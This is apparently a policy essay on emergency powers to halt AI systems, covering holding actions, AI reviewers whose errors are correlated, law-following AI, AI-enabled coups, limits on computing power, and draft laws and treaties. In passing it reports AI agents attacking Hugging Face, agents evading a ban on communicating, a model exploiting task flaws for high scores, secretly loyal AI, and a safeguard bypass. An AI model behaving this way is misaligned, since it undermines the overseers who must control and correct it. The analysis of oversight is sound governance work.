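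A rule or a button may do little if people aren't in the habit of using it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes a man who got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. People walked past him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, want the American government to write plans for particular AI emergencies, decide in advance what would trigger them, and run regular drills. This seems sensible, although they offer no evidence that drills would work for AI.

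Stock markets provide better evidence that a rule fixed in advance can work at machine speed. On 6 May 2010, a large investor's automated program was selling futures contracts that tracked American share prices as their price fell fast. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but barely added to their holdings. The exchange's software then calculated that the next trades would push the price down too far, and stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, the price steadied when trading resumed, and it soon began to recover. Nobody had to understand the crash to stop it, and American regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation.

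The pause covered only that futures market. Many individual shares kept collapsing for several more minutes, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. An enforcer would have the same problem if it paused an AI system on one company's servers while copies kept running on another's.

A badly chosen trigger can also make a crisis worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped. The rule ended trading early on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it. A company that expected an enforcer to shut it down at a certain threshold might also rush to finish its work first.

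AI developers have begun to set their own triggers, but the danger a model poses is much harder to measure than a price on an exchange, and the developer usually does the measuring. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Chinese regulators require developers to adopt policies committing them in advance to safeguards that apply once a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI has such a policy, in which it promises to halt further development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity. According to Perez, it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, while development continued. The policy had no rule for doubtful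 cases, so the company had to decide for itself what its promise required.

Many useful protocols do not depend on the details of the emergency. The nurses' routine works for any patient, and a rule could likewise require an enforcer to confirm, before any raid, that it has the right building and that two independent sources support the alarm. Schmitt would object that nobody can write a protocol for an emergency that nobody has imagined, and advance rules are indeed much weaker at telling an enforcer what to do about a new kind of threat once it has confirmed the threat is real.

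### Holding actions at machine speed

Founders could let machines act without permission, but only by taking holding actions from a short list, each of which would lapse within hours unless a named person confirmed it. Perez proposes something similar for national law. An agency could order companies that run AI infrastructure, such as data-centre operators, to interrupt a particular activity to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary.

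The closure of American airspace on 11 September 2001 was a good holding action. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, notes that the aviation authority shut the airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. This was expensive, but it removed a whole class of threat before anyone knew how many hijackers there were, and airlines began flying again two days later. However, people made that decision, so it provides little evidence about whether machines would choose as well.

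Suppose an enforcer's monitors find at 2 a.m. that a data centre seems to have started a forbidden training run. The enforcer's system cuts the grid supply and blocks the backup generators, which would otherwise keep the computers running. The power comes back at 8 a.m. unless three of five duty officers, each from a different country, vote to keep it off. If the alarm was false, the developer can probably restart from its last saved copy, losing the night and perhaps an hour or two of earlier work.

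Even a six-hour power cut can do permanent harm, since someone may die or go bankrupt if the same building runs a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Perez points out that cutting the power may also corrupt the logs that would show whether the alarm was right. Disconnecting the building from the internet first would preserve more evidence and stop a model from being copied out, but it would also cut off other customers and might let the training continue.

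Cutting the power is a poor remedy if the threat is an AI agent that has already moved elsewhere. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt a running agent, from the model itself to the electricity supply, and different companies usually control them. An agent's program may restart on another server, and stopping it anywhere can prevent future actions but will not recall the messages it has sent or the payments it has made.

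The effects of a longer cut are harder to reverse. After several days, customers may move to another company, and after a few months the staff may have left and a rival may have taken the lead. The enforcer could do the same damage with six-hour cuts by cutting the power again each time it came back, much as Hindenburg kept finding new grounds to dissolve the Reichstag. A second cut should require new evidence, and perhaps the officers' consent before it starts.

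The most serious objection is that the duty officers will be tempted to confirm whatever the machine has done, because if they cannot agree by 8 a.m., the electricity comes back on and any real threat resumes. Having a vote does not make their judgment independent. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in the Gulf mistook a British aircraft for an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the system's classification, and killed both airmen. The officers' six hours are much better than a minute, but only if they have their own data and a milder fallback, such as leaving the building powered but disconnected.

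Sometimes nobody can stop the system. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI, and resolved many of the disputed cases himself. In 632 of them, a stop was conceivable but nobody had the authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) to carry it out. However, among the 35 of these that involved highly autonomous systems, technology was missing in 30. This group is small and mostly vehicles and robots, and autonomy was one of the hardest things to classify. Still, the result suggests that a law authorising holding actions would also have to make companies build the means to carry them out.

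### AI systems that review and refuse

The verifying system in Neyman's design could read a raid order and the evidence for it in seconds, at any hour, and record its reasons for a court to read later. Some evidence suggests that automated monitoring detects problems in time. A monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but people let the test continue.

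The main technical problem is that a reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system it reviews. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students write the same program independently and ran every version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Language models have a similar weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on one set of questions. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which his two models had agreed and changed the classification of five, but he chose difficult cases, so this is not a general error rate.

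A simple model shows why adding reviewers does not solve this. Suppose a share *s* of wrongful actions would fool every reviewer, for example because they all see the same faked data. Each reviewer independently misses a share *m* of the rest. If all *n* reviewers must approve an action, the share of wrongful actions that gets through is

*s* + (1 − *s*) · *m*^*n*

Each reviewer also blocks a share *b* of justified actions by mistake, so together they block 1 − (1 − *b*)^*n* of them. The table uses invented values of *s* = 0.04, *m* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.02.

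| Reviewers who must all approve | Wrongful actions that get through | Justified actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 18.3% |

The second reviewer is very useful, but the third hardly helps because most of the remaining errors are shared. It would be better to reduce *s* by giving the reviewers different data and having different developers train them. Requiring unanimous approval only for irreversible actions would also help, because a mistaken refusal would then usually leave a holding action in place.

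As with automated soldiers, the check is only as independent as the people who train and update the reviewer and choose what it sees. If the enforcer's own staff did these jobs, the review would be one of Dyzenhaus's grey holes. Governments that distrust each other could each train a reviewer, and the enforcer's machines could be built to require valid approval from several of them. The reviewers would have to be prevented from communicating freely, which OpenAI's agents managed to do in July 2026. No one should be able to change a reviewer during an emergency.

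In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the people they work for order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals but not bound by law, which they consider most dangerous when the principal is a government.

A ruler who wants to arrest a parliament has usually needed many people to carry out the order, some of whom might refuse, delay or warn the victims. Members of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament during the coup of August 1991, and the hesitation of South Korean soldiers helped to defeat martial law in 2024. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought argues that AI could let a small group seize power without this cooperation. The group could make AI systems loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, and deploy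 them throughout a government or an army.

Copies of one AI system also lack the variety of a group of people. If each of 100 soldiers had an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, the chance that at least one would refuse would be more than 99 per cent. A hundred copies of the same system would probably all refuse or all obey, so the chance of any refusal might still be 5 per cent. One refusal rarely stops an army, but it can alert others. Human refusal is unreliable too, and many soldiers and police have carried out terrible orders. A well-trained system could in principle refuse every unlawful order.

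Training a system to obey the law does not help much if the person giving orders can change the law. The Reichstag Fire Decree made the subsequent arrests largely lawful under German law, so a law-following police robot might well have carried them out. Prohibitions such as the one on detaining members of the overseeing council would therefore have to hold regardless of the law or any emergency order. Even these prohibitions depend on the machine having accurate information, since a commander could tell it that the council's building is a terrorist base.

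People can also remove or bypass an AI system's refusals. Three days after Anthropic, an AI company, released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the American government pointed to a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and already known. Forethought recommends that governments and developers write rules against AI helping with coups, test whether systems follow them, and audit systems for secret loyalties. These measures are worth having, but outsiders would need repeated access to the machines in use to know that the rules were still in place.

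### Slowing the threat

Slowing AI development would give every kind of human check more time. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement urging countries to build the means to deliberately slow automated AI development. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He also proposed agreeing on capability levels that companies would not pass until they had met stated conditions. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day.

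There is evidence that companies can slow down when they want to. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had undone some of a model's training in February after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in its tasks to get high scores. It had also frozen some of its training environments in April. It did not make either step public at the time. Outside evaluators might make such pauses visible, which would make them easier for rivals to believe and copy.

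Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, proposed an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development if governments decide to. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours a halt, but they argue that even people who don't want one should want the ability to impose it. The founders of a world enforcer could take the same view, because tracking the world's specialised chips takes years and an emergency might leave only days.

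Limits on computing power could give checks more time to keep up with AI. A draft treaty from the same institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Owners of advanced chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in monitored buildings.

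Sixteen of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so even at full speed they would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the banned level. A data centre with 100,000 of them could reach the banned level in less than three hours. Inspectors who heard about such a run after it started would probably arrive too late. The draft therefore requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to give written approval before any run above the lower limit begins. The inspectors can then take weeks over a check that they might otherwise have to finish in minutes.

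If some countries slow AI development, others may not. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries agreed to pause together, everyone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A global limit would have to bind countries that had not agreed to it, and someone would have to enforce it. Slowing AI development could therefore give people more time to check a world enforcer, but it could also be one of the main reasons to create one.

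Computing limits would also weaken as developers learned to train better models with less computation, which is why the draft restricts some AI research too. The enforcer would then have to monitor what researchers were working on, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. Slower development would not address existing systems or a pathogen that someone has already made. As Perez notes, the pacing proposals do not settle who may stop a system that is already running.

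### What draft treaties and laws say about urgent action

Few governments have given anyone the power to stop an AI system. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for a stop in only seven. Only three of these, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running. The European law requires a stop button on high-risk systems but does not let any public authority press it. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, but that is slower.

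The provisions that come closest to an emergency power differ most in how they end.

| Provision | Trigger | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Protective Action" in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Credible evidence of forbidden work towards superintelligence | Any member state | The coalition certifies that the work has stopped, or the acting state decides the threat has gone |
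| Urgent change to computing limits, same draft | Waiting would pose a security risk | The head of the technical body | After 30 days, unless the Executive Council approves it |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill of July 2026 | A defined incident has happened | The Secretary of Homeland Security | No time limit |
| Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026 | A serious incident | The responsible state agencies | No rule on who may approve a restart |
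| South Korea's informatisation law | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency | No rule on who may approve a restart |

The draft treaty's strictest time limit applies to one of its mildest powers, changing a computing limit. Such a change is easy to reverse and lapses after 30 days unless approved. But a state may take a Protective Action, which can include sabotage, seizing chips or an airstrike, and explain it afterwards. Scher and colleagues call these actions a last resort, to be used after measures such as sanctions unless time is short. They also argue that no agreement could stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. That is probably true of great powers, but the treaty would add legal cover, since other members would promise not to retaliate.

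The draft's Executive Council would review every Protective Action after the fact. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and decide only by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. Baruch saw the same flaw in the veto. Members could also raise a complaint under a faster procedure, which would give the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The drafters hope this is quick enough that states will wait before acting. It would be quick enough for many training runs, but not for agents that can take over several computer clusters within 13 hours.

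The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model from running and to cut off users' access. A company could challenge an order within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have to answer within five days, and a federal appeals court could then review the order. This is close to a holding action with prompt review, except that nothing makes the order expire. The bill had not become law when Perez wrote in October 2026. It would also apply only after an incident had happened, which would be too late for the worst catastrophes.

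More governments have required AI developers to report incidents than have created a power to act on those reports. California requires large developers to report to an authority within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to Zhang and colleagues. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

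Ortega would have a government agency receive the 24-hour notice and coordinate the emergency response. Nuclear regulators do much the same, and operators must report to them within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. Neither California nor New York specifies what the office that receives a report should do with it. The reporting period also starts only when somebody discovers the incident, so a 24-hour rule would not have helped Hugging Face during the weekend of the attack.

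The American government has already stopped an AI model without any of these provisions. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from that model and a more powerful version of it. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages and was fully restored by 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The government never published the order, stated its legal basis or disclosed a specific security finding, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the alarm was justified.
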